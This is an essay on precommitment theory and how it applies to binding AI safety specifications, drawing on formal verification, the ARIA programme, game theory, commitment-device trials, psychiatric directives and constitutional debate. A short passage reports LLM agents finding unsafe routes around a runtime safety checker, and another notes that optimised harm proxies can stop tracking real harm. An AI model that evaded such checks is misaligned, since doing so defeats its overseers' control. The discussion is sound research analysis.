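# Precommitment and credible commitment as the case for binding AI safety specifications

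## What it means to bind an AI safety specification

Precommitment means restricting one's own later options, or making them less attractive, in order to get a better result. The usual illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, but Circe has warned him that their song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and orders them to hold their course whatever he does. When he hears the song, he goes temporarily mad and fights the ropes, but the men refuse to release him and the ship gets past.

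Ulysses' precommitment has three parts: foresight, a constraint and a crew. Without Circe's warning, he would have had no reason to ask for rope. The rope stops him from throwing himself overboard. People tend to forget the crew, but Ulysses is their captain, and the rope would not hold him if he could order them to untie it. He prevents this by plugging their ears with wax and ordering them in advance not to release him.

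The same problem arises in AI governance. A safety specification is a precise, checkable statement of what an AI system may or may not bring about. A developer or government might write one today, when it sees the risks clearly, and want to abandon it later, when it sees the profits from a dangerous system or the progress of a rival. The case for binding is that it may be better to remove that option in advance. A short forum post, *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, compares AI to the Sirens' song, then adds an awkward sequel in which the crew unties Ulysses and he orders the ship back, or finds a new crew of ignorant sailors to take him. Ulysses only had to hold out until he was out of earshot, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a developer whose systems grow more valuable every year.

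A commitment device is anything that restricts a party's later choices, such as a law, a deposit, a third party with the power to say no, or a hardware lock. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. A general who burns the bridges behind him makes his threat to stand and fight credible, because the enemy can see that his army cannot retreat. Time inconsistency occurs when the plan that is best now is not the one its maker will prefer when it is time to act.

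Madness is a special cause of time inconsistency, and a sane developer can be time-inconsistent too. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any system that fails a safety test, because the promise wins customers and reassures regulators. By the time a system fails, the customers have signed, the regulators have moved on, and keeping the promise would only cost the developer money.

### World model, specification, verifier

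A commitment can bind only if its terms are definite. A promise to "act responsibly" leaves so much to interpretation that its maker can keep it while doing almost anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives one detailed account of a checkable alternative. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

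For a system that proposes new drug molecules, the specification might cap how toxic a molecule may be. Applying the cap requires a world model that predicts a molecule's effect on a patient from its chemical structure. As the paper points out, even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. The verifier then has to show that no output exceeds the cap, or set an upper bound on the probability that one does. Verification by mathematical proof is called formal verification.

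The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after "collective deliberation". The world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation. Ordinary testing does not qualify. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, put standardised test suites at level 2, and hold that only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

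Because the proof of safety is "relative to the world model", its guarantee in the real world depends on how accurate that model is. The paper gives a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then the real-world probability of safety is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps but only about 37 per cent over a thousand, because each step is another chance for the model to be wrong.

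### What researchers had achieved by late 2026

All this describes a research programme, and its results on the most important problems are still limited. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents built on large language models, systems that plan and act through software tools or robots. They found none that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

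They see the specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the intended meaning. A verifier working from an inaccurate translation could produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

Monitoring an agent while it runs is the more mature approach. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by about 65 per cent, though such guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. In another study, of agents that handle transactions, a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. These figures are tentative. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the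 lowest grade of certainty because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

Dalrymple also directed a programme that tried to build such a system at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with £59m in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In early 2024, the plan was to demonstrate frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it. AI then advanced faster than the plan had anticipated. ARIA stopped the part that would have funded a team to develop specialised models because, as Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. The agency also cancelled a funding round for cyber-physical applications (software that controls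 physical processes, as in a power grid), and conceded that its hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available had proved false.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis dated May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, describes moving £18m into tools for modelling and proof, puts cybersecurity first among the applications, and judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's latest list, *Funded projects*, shows that some of the theory teams have closed their work, others are still active, and cybersecurity money is still on offer. Ammann's judgement about consensus concerns other people's willingness to sign up, so a better theorem prover alone would not have changed it.

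Ordinary software is further along. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. More recently, Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists company announcements of AI-assisted proofs. In one, Harmonic reports that an AI agent fixed bugs in a library for big-number arithmetic and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. People can specify correct behaviour in cases like that, but nobody can yet do so for "harms no one". So a proposal to bind an AI safety specification in late 2026 can realistically cover either a narrow technical rule or a broader rule that people enforce on one another through inspection and law.

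### Breaking a rule and changing it

Even perfect verification would settle only half of the matter, because a party has two ways out of a rule. It can violate the rule by breaking it while it is in force, or amend it through whatever procedure allows change. People often conflate the two when they call a rule "binding" or "enforced", but a specification can be extremely hard to violate and trivially easy to amend.

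The company with the drug-discovery system stores its toxicity cap, set to 10, in a file. A flawless verifier checks every molecule against the file and blocks any that exceed the cap. When the system finds a very lucrative molecule with a toxicity of 40, the verifier blocks it. The research director changes the cap to 50 and runs the check again. The molecule now passes with a valid proof, and the company's record correctly shows no violations.

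Before that day, the company had made no commitment about its own conduct. An outsider who read the file on Monday knew only what the system would do on Monday. The specification did bind the AI system and any employee without authority to edit the file, which is useful because it catches malfunctions and people in a hurry. But it did not bind the research director, whose promise was the one outsiders cared about.

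Let *v* be what a party loses by violating a rule and *a* what it loses by amending it. A party that wants out will choose whichever option loses it less, so the strength of the commitment is the smaller of the two, min(*v*, *a*). In the example, *v* is enormous but *a* is close to zero, so the commitment is worth close to zero. A charter that no procedure can change but nobody enforces is just as weak, because *v* is close to zero. Once *v* exceeds *a*, more enforcement does not strengthen the commitment of a party that has the power to amend.

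Proofs and hardware checks raise *v*. Raising *a* requires an amendment rule, such as a waiting period, a supermajority or the consent of an outside body. The strictest option is to have no valid procedure for change, which makes the rule an unamendable constraint. The definition of guaranteed safe AI is concerned with *v*. It partly covers how a society should first choose its risk criteria, but leaves open who may revise them afterwards. Ammann's plans for the toolkit favour easy revision, with workflows in which people and AI systems update specifications as they learn more. That is sensible engineering, but anyone who wants to use this technology to make a commitment will have to add the amendment rule themselves.

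### Temptation and rivalry

Robert Strotz, an economist, and Thomas Schelling independently published the modern idea of precommitment in 1956, and each addressed a problem that AI developers also face. Strotz wrote about a person who wants to impose present intentions on a short-sighted future self. Schelling wrote about a negotiator who restricts his own options so that the other side will believe him.

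Strotz's problem can arise with only one party. The developer that promised to withhold a failed system would be tempted to release it even without competitors, because the system would still be worth money. The commitment device has to hold when that temptation comes, but nobody else needs to know it exists.

Schelling's problem arises only when there is a rival. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves, by keeping to a safety specification that slows them down, or to race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

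| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B restrains, developer A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. The payoffs are the same for B, so each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is reckless or weak-willed. Promising to restrain does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs.

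A commitment device changes the payoffs. If each developer lodges a deposit *d* that it forfeits by racing, then racing yields 5 − *d* against a restrained rival and 1 − *d* against a racing one, so any deposit above 2 makes restraint the better choice in both cases. But if a clause lets either party withdraw its deposit by giving notice and paying a fee of 0.5, a developer can give notice, race, and collect 4.5 against a rival that keeps to the deal, all without violating it. Deterring this requires min(*v*, *a*) > 2, meaning that the penalty for violation, *v*, and the price of amendment, *a*, must both exceed 2.

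Binding against a rival also has requirements that binding for self-control does not. The commitment has to be mutual, or at least conditional on what the other side does, because if A alone commits to restraint, B races and gets 5 while A gets 0. B also has to be able to inspect A's commitment, or it has no reason to restrain itself. Proofs could help here because checking one is far easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of an adequate checker at a few hundred lines of code, which B could run itself. But as Ammann observes, B would also need good reason to trust that the proof pertains to the system in question.

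How much binding is needed depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about those. If an accident by a lone racer would hurt everybody, the racer's payoff might be 2 rather than 5, in which case restraint is already the best reply to restraint. Each developer would then mainly need reassurance that the other sees the payoffs the same way.

Despite these benefits, binding a specification carries the risk of lock-in. A specification that nobody can change preserves its authors' mistakes along with their good intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect mistakes, which is that a measurable proxy for "harm" that works in normal situations may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. When that happens, the same restrictions that stopped people from abandoning the specification under temptation also stop them from correcting it.

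## Binding oneself against a later temptation

An extra option normally does no harm, because a person who does not want it can ignore it. But a time-inconsistent person may later take an option they now want to avoid, so paying to remove it in advance can be worthwhile.

People bound themselves against later temptation long before economists explained why. As George Ainslie recounts in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that the poor preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts, even though buying in bulk would have been cheaper. Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, was the first to trace the need for such tactics to how people discount the future.

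### Why a rational agent discards options

Strotz imagines a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over time and picks the plan that looks best today. The person weights each future date by its distance from the present, so the weights change as the dates draw nearer. Strotz proved that the person will confirm the plan at every later review only if the weights shrink by the same proportion each period, so that a date *t* periods away has weight *k*ᵗ. In that case, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. With any other pattern, the person will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

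Shefrin (2025) describes people who decide in advance which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. A developer would be doing the same if it set a limit on acceptable risk and raised it once a system exceeded the limit.

A person who foresees a later temptation can precommit, which means binding their later self to the plan. They can also use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan that their later self will not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Someone who always finishes a packet of biscuits once it is open could precommit by giving the packet to a neighbour, or plan consistently by leaving it unopened. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his annual salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest he would have earned by being paid sooner.

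Schelling turned to self-control in the mid-1970s, after joining an American committee on substance abuse. He began to describe a person's inner struggle as a contest between two selves, modeled on the Cold War. Jon Elster, a philosopher and political scientist, then made Ulysses the central figure of the subject in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which treats precommitment as a general strategy for acting rationally.

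Elster returned to the question in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), where he lists four reasons for binding oneself: passion, preference change, time inconsistency caused by impatience, and time inconsistency caused by strategic interaction. These causes are easy to confuse because the remedy looks the same in each case.

The Sirens inspire passion, which overwhelms a person's judgement and then passes. Impatience can affect even a calm person, who can put off a tax return every day for a month. Strategic interaction involves somebody else's response. A parent threatens to cancel a holiday unless the children behave, but once they have misbehaved, the parent would still rather go, and children who know this will ignore the threat.

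The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates preference change with a young Russian nobleman who has socialist ideals, expects to inherit large estates, and fears that age will make him conservative. The nobleman signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to.

The cause of a later change of mind matters when choosing how to bind oneself. People bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves ignorant of them. A one-day delay may protect against a passion that lasts an hour, but it would not protect against a conservative turn that lasts for the rest of the nobleman's life.

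### The present-bias model

Economists often represent impatience with a present-bias model. The person counts a present payoff in full and multiplies every later payoff by a number β between 0 and 1. (A fuller version also discounts each further period at a constant rate, which this example leaves out.)

Suppose that yielding to a temptation brings a gain of 6 tomorrow and a loss of 10 the day after, and that β is 0.5.

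| | Gain from yielding | Cost of yielding | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's self** | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −2 |
| **Tomorrow's self** | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +1 |

Today's self halves both the gain of 6 and the later loss of 10, so yielding looks worse by 2. Tomorrow the gain will be immediate, so the person will halve only the loss and yield, because 6 exceeds 5. Today's self would therefore give up as much as 2 for a device that prevents this. The conflict arises whenever β, the weight on delayed outcomes, is below 0.6, because 6 then exceeds 10β.

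A penalty that falls due at the moment of yielding works if it exceeds the 1 that tomorrow's self expects to gain. A penalty that falls due a day later has to exceed 2, because tomorrow's self will halve it too.

On this account, people should bind themselves all the time, and Strotz asked why they don't. His answer was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to pay for options as well as for constraints. Suppose that, in the example, there is a probability *q* that the loss of 10 never arrives. Binding saves today's self 2 with probability 1 − *q*, but with probability *q* it gives up a harmless gain that today's self values at 3. The expected value of binding is therefore 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*. It falls from 2 to 1 if there is a 20 per cent chance that the temptation is harmless, and to zero if the chance is 40 per cent.

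So far, we have assumed that the person knows their own β. Let β̂ be their estimate of it. Someone with a β̂ of 1 expects to value yielding tomorrow at 6 − 10 = −4, and so expects to resist. They decline a commitment device, and then yield when tomorrow comes.

An estimate that is nearly right can lead to an even worse result. With a β̂ of 0.55, the person expects tomorrow's self to gain only 0.5 by yielding, and might think an immediate penalty of 0.6 is enough. A much larger penalty would be safer, but it would also hurt more if an emergency forced the person to break the rule. The actual gain is 1, so tomorrow's self yields anyway and incurs the penalty. Today's self values yielding at −2 and the penalty at −0.3, and would have been better off without the device.

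### What happened when researchers offered people commitment devices

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people want to be constrained. A bank in the Philippines offered randomly chosen clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals until they reached a goal they had set themselves. Of those offered the account, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, bank savings in the whole group offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by about 80 per cent relative to the control group.

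*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of a harsher commitment device, offered to smokers in the Philippines. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, it raised the pass rate by roughly 27 percentage points among the small, self-selected group who accepted.

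Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) studied low-income savers in the Philippines who signed up for a plan of regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, like the person with a β̂ of 0.55. John argues that many had chosen penalties too weak to make them keep up their deposits. Bad luck could also make a poor household miss a deposit, but the model predicts this pattern, in which people lose money on a commitment device that doesn't change their behaviour.

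Reviews of the wider literature have found modest take-up and benefits. In the 33 studies of take-up published by 2022, typically 10 to 30 per cent of people accepted a commitment contract. Sheridan and colleagues (2019), in a meta-analysis of commitment devices for weight loss, found an average short-term benefit of 1.5 kg, based on three trials with 409 participants. Berkemeyer and colleagues (2023) reviewed a broader set of behavioural interventions for physical activity and found a small effect that disappeared at follow-up. However, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) found in a trial at a large American company that an incentive followed by an optional commitment contract raised gym attendance for several years.

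These trials show that binding can change behaviour, but they also give reasons to be wary of relying on the people who need it to bind themselves. Most people decline the offer, and someone who does not expect to be tempted has no reason to accept. Those who do accept may set the penalty too low.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

The savers and smokers could lose money, but some people with severe mental illness ask for a much stronger constraint, the use of force against them. In a psychiatric Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a person who is well asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. These contracts suit conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which severe episodes recur and people often lose and then regain the ability to make treatment decisions.

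Most countries allow compulsory treatment, but the threshold is high. Matthé Scholten, an ethicist quoted in Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023), points out that social and financial damage often happens before a patient meets it. During a manic episode, a person can spend a great deal of money without being dangerous enough to be treated against their will. A directive lets them set an earlier trigger for treatment, such as a partner noticing particular behaviour.

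The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008, and a new Act replaced the original provisions in 2020. Under the Dutch government's 2018 text of that Act, the patient and the clinician responsible for their care write down the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, what the treatment may consist of, how long it may last, when it must end, and how long the directive is valid. An independent doctor or other designated expert must state whether the patient can judge their own interests in the matter. The patient, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign the directive.

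The patient can amend or revoke the directive at any time, but only by going through the same procedure, including the independent check. The difficulty of amendment (*a* in the previous section) therefore depends on the patient's state when they ask. A patient who is well and has changed their mind can pass the check, but a patient in the middle of a manic episode probably cannot. The research director who raised the toxicity cap faced no such check.

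*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) reports that completion rates in the Dutch system have stayed very low and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of a directive. The researchers interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert, almost all with direct experience of directives. One patient said that without the directive the hospital could not admit them, because they never became dangerous enough. But getting legal authorisation was slow and complicated, which is a serious defect because a directive is meant to make treatment start sooner. An earlier critique, *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), warned that too many detailed rules would get in the way of empowering patients. The Dutch government has drafted amendments to the Act, partly to make it more workable.

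Patients elsewhere seem to like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that a British charity sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of those supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

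True support could be much lower, because the response rate was only 5.61 per cent, counting carers, and respondents were first told that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Still, many supporters knew what they were endorsing, since 36 per cent of those who gave reasons had experienced involuntary detention, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents.

### Which self has the better claim

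One objection is that the later self may be right, since that self undergoes the treatment and knows what the situation is like. Gergel and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the people who rejected directives considered their thinking valid when ill. One respondent wrote that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life forward, and feared that no psychiatrist would believe it.

Strotz saw the same difficulty in economics. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who live off one estate. Each year the eldest divides the proceeds, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The eldest may want to lock his preferred division into an irrevocable trust, but being first does not make the brothers he favours more deserving.

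As a practical answer, Strotz suggested trusting a person's decisions about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. In the example with β, today's self is impartial between tomorrow and the day after because both are still in the future. But an earlier self is not always impartial. Someone who borrows money for a holiday gets the pleasure now and binds a later self to repay the loan, and Strotz counts this as precommitment too. So the earlier self's claim to bind the later one depends on having nothing to gain at the later one's expense.

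Most of the patients in the survey instead held that the later self's judgement is impaired, so the later refusal does not express a considered view. On this reasoning, the earlier self has no authority merely for being earlier, and a patient who changes their mind while well would be free to revoke the directive. A systematic review of the ethical debate, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (2023), accordingly favours directives that take account of the patient's decision-making capacity, with safeguards that include independent review.

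The reply works only if someone can establish the impairment without using the refusal as evidence. If a clinician treats disagreement with the directive as proof of illness, the patient can never successfully object, and the clinician can't tell a mistaken directive from a sound one.

*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) gives the first case report of a directive in use. "Jessica", an Englishwoman with bipolar disorder, had needed four earlier hospital admissions. When well, she wrote in her directive that she should be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and she told the researchers that clinicians should follow the directive whatever she said at the time. When she became manic, she told them to disregard it, saying she had been depressed when she wrote it.

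There was some truth in this. The team had postponed a drafting meeting because she was depressed. But the directive recorded her recovery in her own words and included a consultant's assessment that she had the capacity to make it. It also listed the signs of her mania, such as sleeplessness, heavy spending and inviting random people into her life. Clinicians could compare these signs with her behaviour without asking whether she agreed with the directive. They detained her. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she endorsed the directive again.

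The researchers chose Jessica's case partly because it captured the experience of self-binding clearly, so it is not evidence of how often directives turn out well. It also shows how unreliable the people expected to carry out a directive can be. Such a directive is not binding under English law, and of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two reported using it to plan her treatment. Both belonged to a team that included members of the research project.

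In his recent essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations, asks how the shipmates know "which Ulysses to trust". Both are their captain, and both give clear orders. One answer is that the earlier Ulysses predicted what the later one would say and told the crew why he would say it. Circe's warning also gave them a reason, independent of whether they liked his later orders, to expect madness at a particular place. If he had begged them to change course because of a rock ahead, neither fact would have justified ignoring him.

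### From a person to an organisation

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a person as a small organisation in which a farsighted planner constrains a short-sighted doer. Treating an organisation as a person is harder, because its members disagree with one another, and Elster himself came to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding. Even an AI developer that behaved like a single person would have to meet demanding conditions before it could rely on the case of Ulysses.

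To bind itself, a developer would have to foresee the temptation. Circe warned Ulysses about the Sirens, and Jessica had decades of experience with her illness. A developer can predict that a failed safety test will one day block a profitable release, and it can write a rule for that occasion, but it is less likely to predict how strong the temptation will be. A developer that chooses its own penalty has the same reasons as John's savers to choose one that is too small.

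Other people would also have to recognise the temptation when it came. That is harder with a company under commercial pressure than with Jessica, whose signs include not sleeping and inviting strangers home. The company will argue in a reasoned memo that the test was too strict or that a rival has changed the situation, and it may be correct. This is a practical problem, because AI developers have already dropped some of their pledges. One remedy would be for a specification to include a list of signs like Jessica's. The list could describe suspect requests, such as one to loosen a limit just after a valuable system has exceeded it, and an outside body could judge whether a given request fits.

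The hardest condition to meet is that whoever makes the commitment must have better judgement than whoever is later bound by it. Jessica's illness impaired her reasoning, and she had lived through enough episodes to know it. A developer has no comparable illness, and in five years it will probably know more about AI than it does now. In this respect, it is more like Parfit's nobleman, who will still be sane at fifty and may know more about farming by then.

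The earlier developer can claim some distance from the temptation, because it weighs public safety against profit before the valuable system exists. Even this claim fails if the developer benefits from the promise immediately and puts off the sacrifice. Strotz noticed that people like to schedule austerity for a future date, and that the US Army of his day attracted volunteers with a furlough that began the day they enlisted. A developer arguably does the same when it wins public trust now with a rule that will constrain only its future models.

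Distance from the temptation also does not improve the developer's knowledge of the facts. That distance is a good reason to bind a rule such as "do not release a system that has failed its safety test", because the temptation there is to give safety too little weight. It is a much weaker reason to freeze the content of the test, since the later developer will probably know better which measurements track real harm.

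## Whether a group can bind itself

Politicians and philosophers have long claimed that a whole people can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did. In 1871 John Potter Stockton, an American senator, described constitutions as "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". On this view, a nation forbids detention without trial in calm times because it expects to be tempted to use it when people are frightened.

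If the claim is right, it should also apply to a group of AI developers or governments that agree on a safety specification. But unlike Ulysses, a group has members who disagree, and other people eventually take their places.

### Constraints that make choice possible

*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) starts with a question from the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. If a nation's laws rest on the consent of its people, why would it live under an old agreement that was deliberately made hard to change? Thomas Jefferson thought it shouldn't. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, quoted in *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), he wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and that enforcing a constitution on a later generation is "an act of force, and not of right".

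Holmes replies that some constraints give people abilities they would otherwise lack. Suppose thirty residents own a block of flats and need to decide whether to mend the roof. If anyone who loses the vote can demand a different voting method, no decision will be final. The residents can act as a group only once everyone gives up the option of reopening the choice of method. This gives them a reason to bind themselves even if they all stay perfectly rational.

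The signatories to an AI agreement would need rules of this kind too. They would have to settle who runs the safety tests, how many votes it takes to act on a result, and when a result is final. Otherwise they would argue about the method again each time a valuable system failed a test.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher and Holmes's main critic, thinks this argument misses the point. A voting method leaves the residents free to choose any repair, or none. He calls that a procedural "pre-decision", and reserves "precommitment" for a constraint that rules out particular decisions, such as a clause that the residents may never sell the building. A safety specification is mostly like that clause, because it is meant to rule out certain outcomes. Holmes has therefore given a good reason to fix the procedures around a specification in advance, but the prohibitions in it need a further argument.

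### Elster's retraction

In 1979 Jon Elster suggested that periodic elections could be seen as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. He took this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), writing that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". He had come to think that treating a society as a large individual is misleading, because constitutions may bind people other than their makers and may not have the power to bind anyone.

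A constitution binds people who are not yet born when it is drafted, but its makers may also be trying to bind their contemporaries. When the Federalist Party lost power in the United States, it tried to entrench itself in the courts. Jefferson, the incoming president, saw what it was doing, and his party repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges, and frightened the Supreme Court into docility. The Federalists were trying to bind opponents who had the power to resist, whereas Ulysses had himself bound.

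Elster's doubt about whether constitutions can bind at all rests on the role of Ulysses' crew, who kept him tied to the mast. He quotes Spinoza, who compared a king to Ulysses because a king can order his judges to ignore any later command that breaks the law. The comparison works for a king because his judges are separate people who can refuse him. But when a whole people tries to bind itself, nobody else is left to enforce the commitment. Thomas Hobbes concluded in 1651 that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound.

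Spinoza's example shows how easily the two problems can occur together. He cites the Persian kings, who could not repeal an established law, and refers to chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. There, officials who want to destroy Daniel effectively bind King Darius by persuading him to sign an irrevocable ban on praying to anyone but the king. Darius regrets the ban as soon as he learns that it condemns Daniel, and he spends the day looking for a way out, but he has to send Daniel to the lions.

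Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too soon. She argues that he and his critics wrongly assume that a commitment is real only if the person who has it chose it, and that people often can't control whether they are committed. She may be right about what the word "commitment" means. But a citizen who asks why a dead generation's rule should constrain her is asking for a justification, and she could accept Rothwell's definition and still not have one.

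### Waldron on disagreement

In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) directly attacks the comparison with Ulysses. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Kis (2009) reconstructs the attack in the following steps before trying to answer it.

Ulysses is entitled to overrule his later self because he knows his later judgement will be impaired. Nations can lose their judgement too, for example in a panic over terrorism. But because panics pass, a compulsory delay before a new law takes effect would deal with them and leave the final decision with the majority. The risk of panic therefore cannot justify a constitution that obstructs a majority that has wanted the same change for twenty years.

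That kind of majority usually exists because people disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of a country supports a strong free-speech clause in 1950, and by 1990 60 per cent think it protects too much abuse. The distribution of opinion has changed without anyone becoming irrational. If we call the 1950 majority the true voice of the people and the 1990 majority a temptation, we are taking the earlier majority's side in the disagreement.

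Waldron also objects that judges have more discretion than Ulysses's crew did. Ulysses gave his men an exact order, so when they held him they were carrying out his decision. A constitution gives judges abstract principles, and they have to work out for themselves what counts as, say, equal treatment. The people have therefore largely handed the decision to the judges.

This last objection applies to broader rules that inspectors and judges have to interpret, but not to a narrow technical specification such as a toxicity cap. A verifier that checks molecules against the cap has nothing to interpret and is carrying out an order.

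The objection from disagreement is harder to answer, but it has a limit. As the philosopher David Estlund points out, Waldron thinks legitimate authority has to accommodate only good-faith or reasonable disagreement. Waldron also warns against assuming the worst about people, and criticises those who write constitutions expecting majorities to trample on minorities. That seems a fair default for citizens voting on each other's rights, but it is less obviously fair for a company that discovers a flaw in a safety test the same week its most valuable system fails it.

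### A better procedure in place of a saner self

Kis accepts that citizens who want change are not mad and that judges use their own judgement, but he argues that precommitment can still be justified. In his view, people can have good reason to bind themselves to one procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions. He calls this difference an epistemic asymmetry between procedures, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement getting worse over time.

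Kis thinks we can often tell which procedure finds the right answers without first agreeing on those answers, for example by looking at how much the decision-makers know and what they stand to gain. This is a reply to the objection that people who disagree about the answers will also disagree about the procedure.

His main example is whether a parliament makes better laws than a direct popular vote. The case for the popular vote relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if the voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters and about 98 per cent with 101.

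But the theorem assumes that voters stay equally well informed as their number grows. Kis argues that they won't. Studying an issue takes each voter the same amount of time however many others there are, while the chance that one vote decides the result falls towards zero, so most people reasonably don't study it. If their ignorance leads them to make the same mistakes, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter has a 49 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 10,001 voters is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Members of a parliament have staff, time and a real chance of affecting the outcome, so they have more reason to study the issue.

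Members of parliament who want to win the next election may give in to voters they believe are wrong. Kis uses this weakness to defend constitutional courts. Judges do not have to win elections, and one person whose rights are at stake can bring a case even if her group is too small to matter in an election. After a court strikes down a law, parliament can rewrite it, and a broad and lasting coalition can amend the constitution. Kis relies on these powers to keep judges from becoming the new rulers, so his defence presupposes that somebody can change the rule.

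This reply helps with AI developers, who have no illness like Jessica's and, on Kis's account, don't need one. A testing body that earns the same fee whether a system passes or fails will tend to judge it more fairly than a team whose bonuses depend on the release. A developer can see this today and bind itself to accept the body's verdict. The body would also have to be competent, since an inspector with no stake in the result but no understanding of the system could easily do worse than the team.

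Kis's argument justifies giving a decision to whoever is best placed to make it, but not fixing the decision itself in advance. A specification could rely on this argument to send disputed cases to an independent tester, but not to freeze the 2026 version of the test.

### Why the powerful obey a text

Even if a people ought to bind itself, it is not clear how it can. Suppose a president with most voters behind him wants to do something that a two-hundred-year-old document forbids. Why would he obey it? Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011) argues that lawyers have mostly ignored this question. They tend to answer that the courts will stop him, but that doesn't explain why a president with an army listens to judges.

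Madison worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers". His solution was to give power to people who would have their own reasons to protect those rights. Levinson points out that this only works if those people have the right incentives and the arrangement that gives them power is hard to overturn. Madison did not explain how either would come about.

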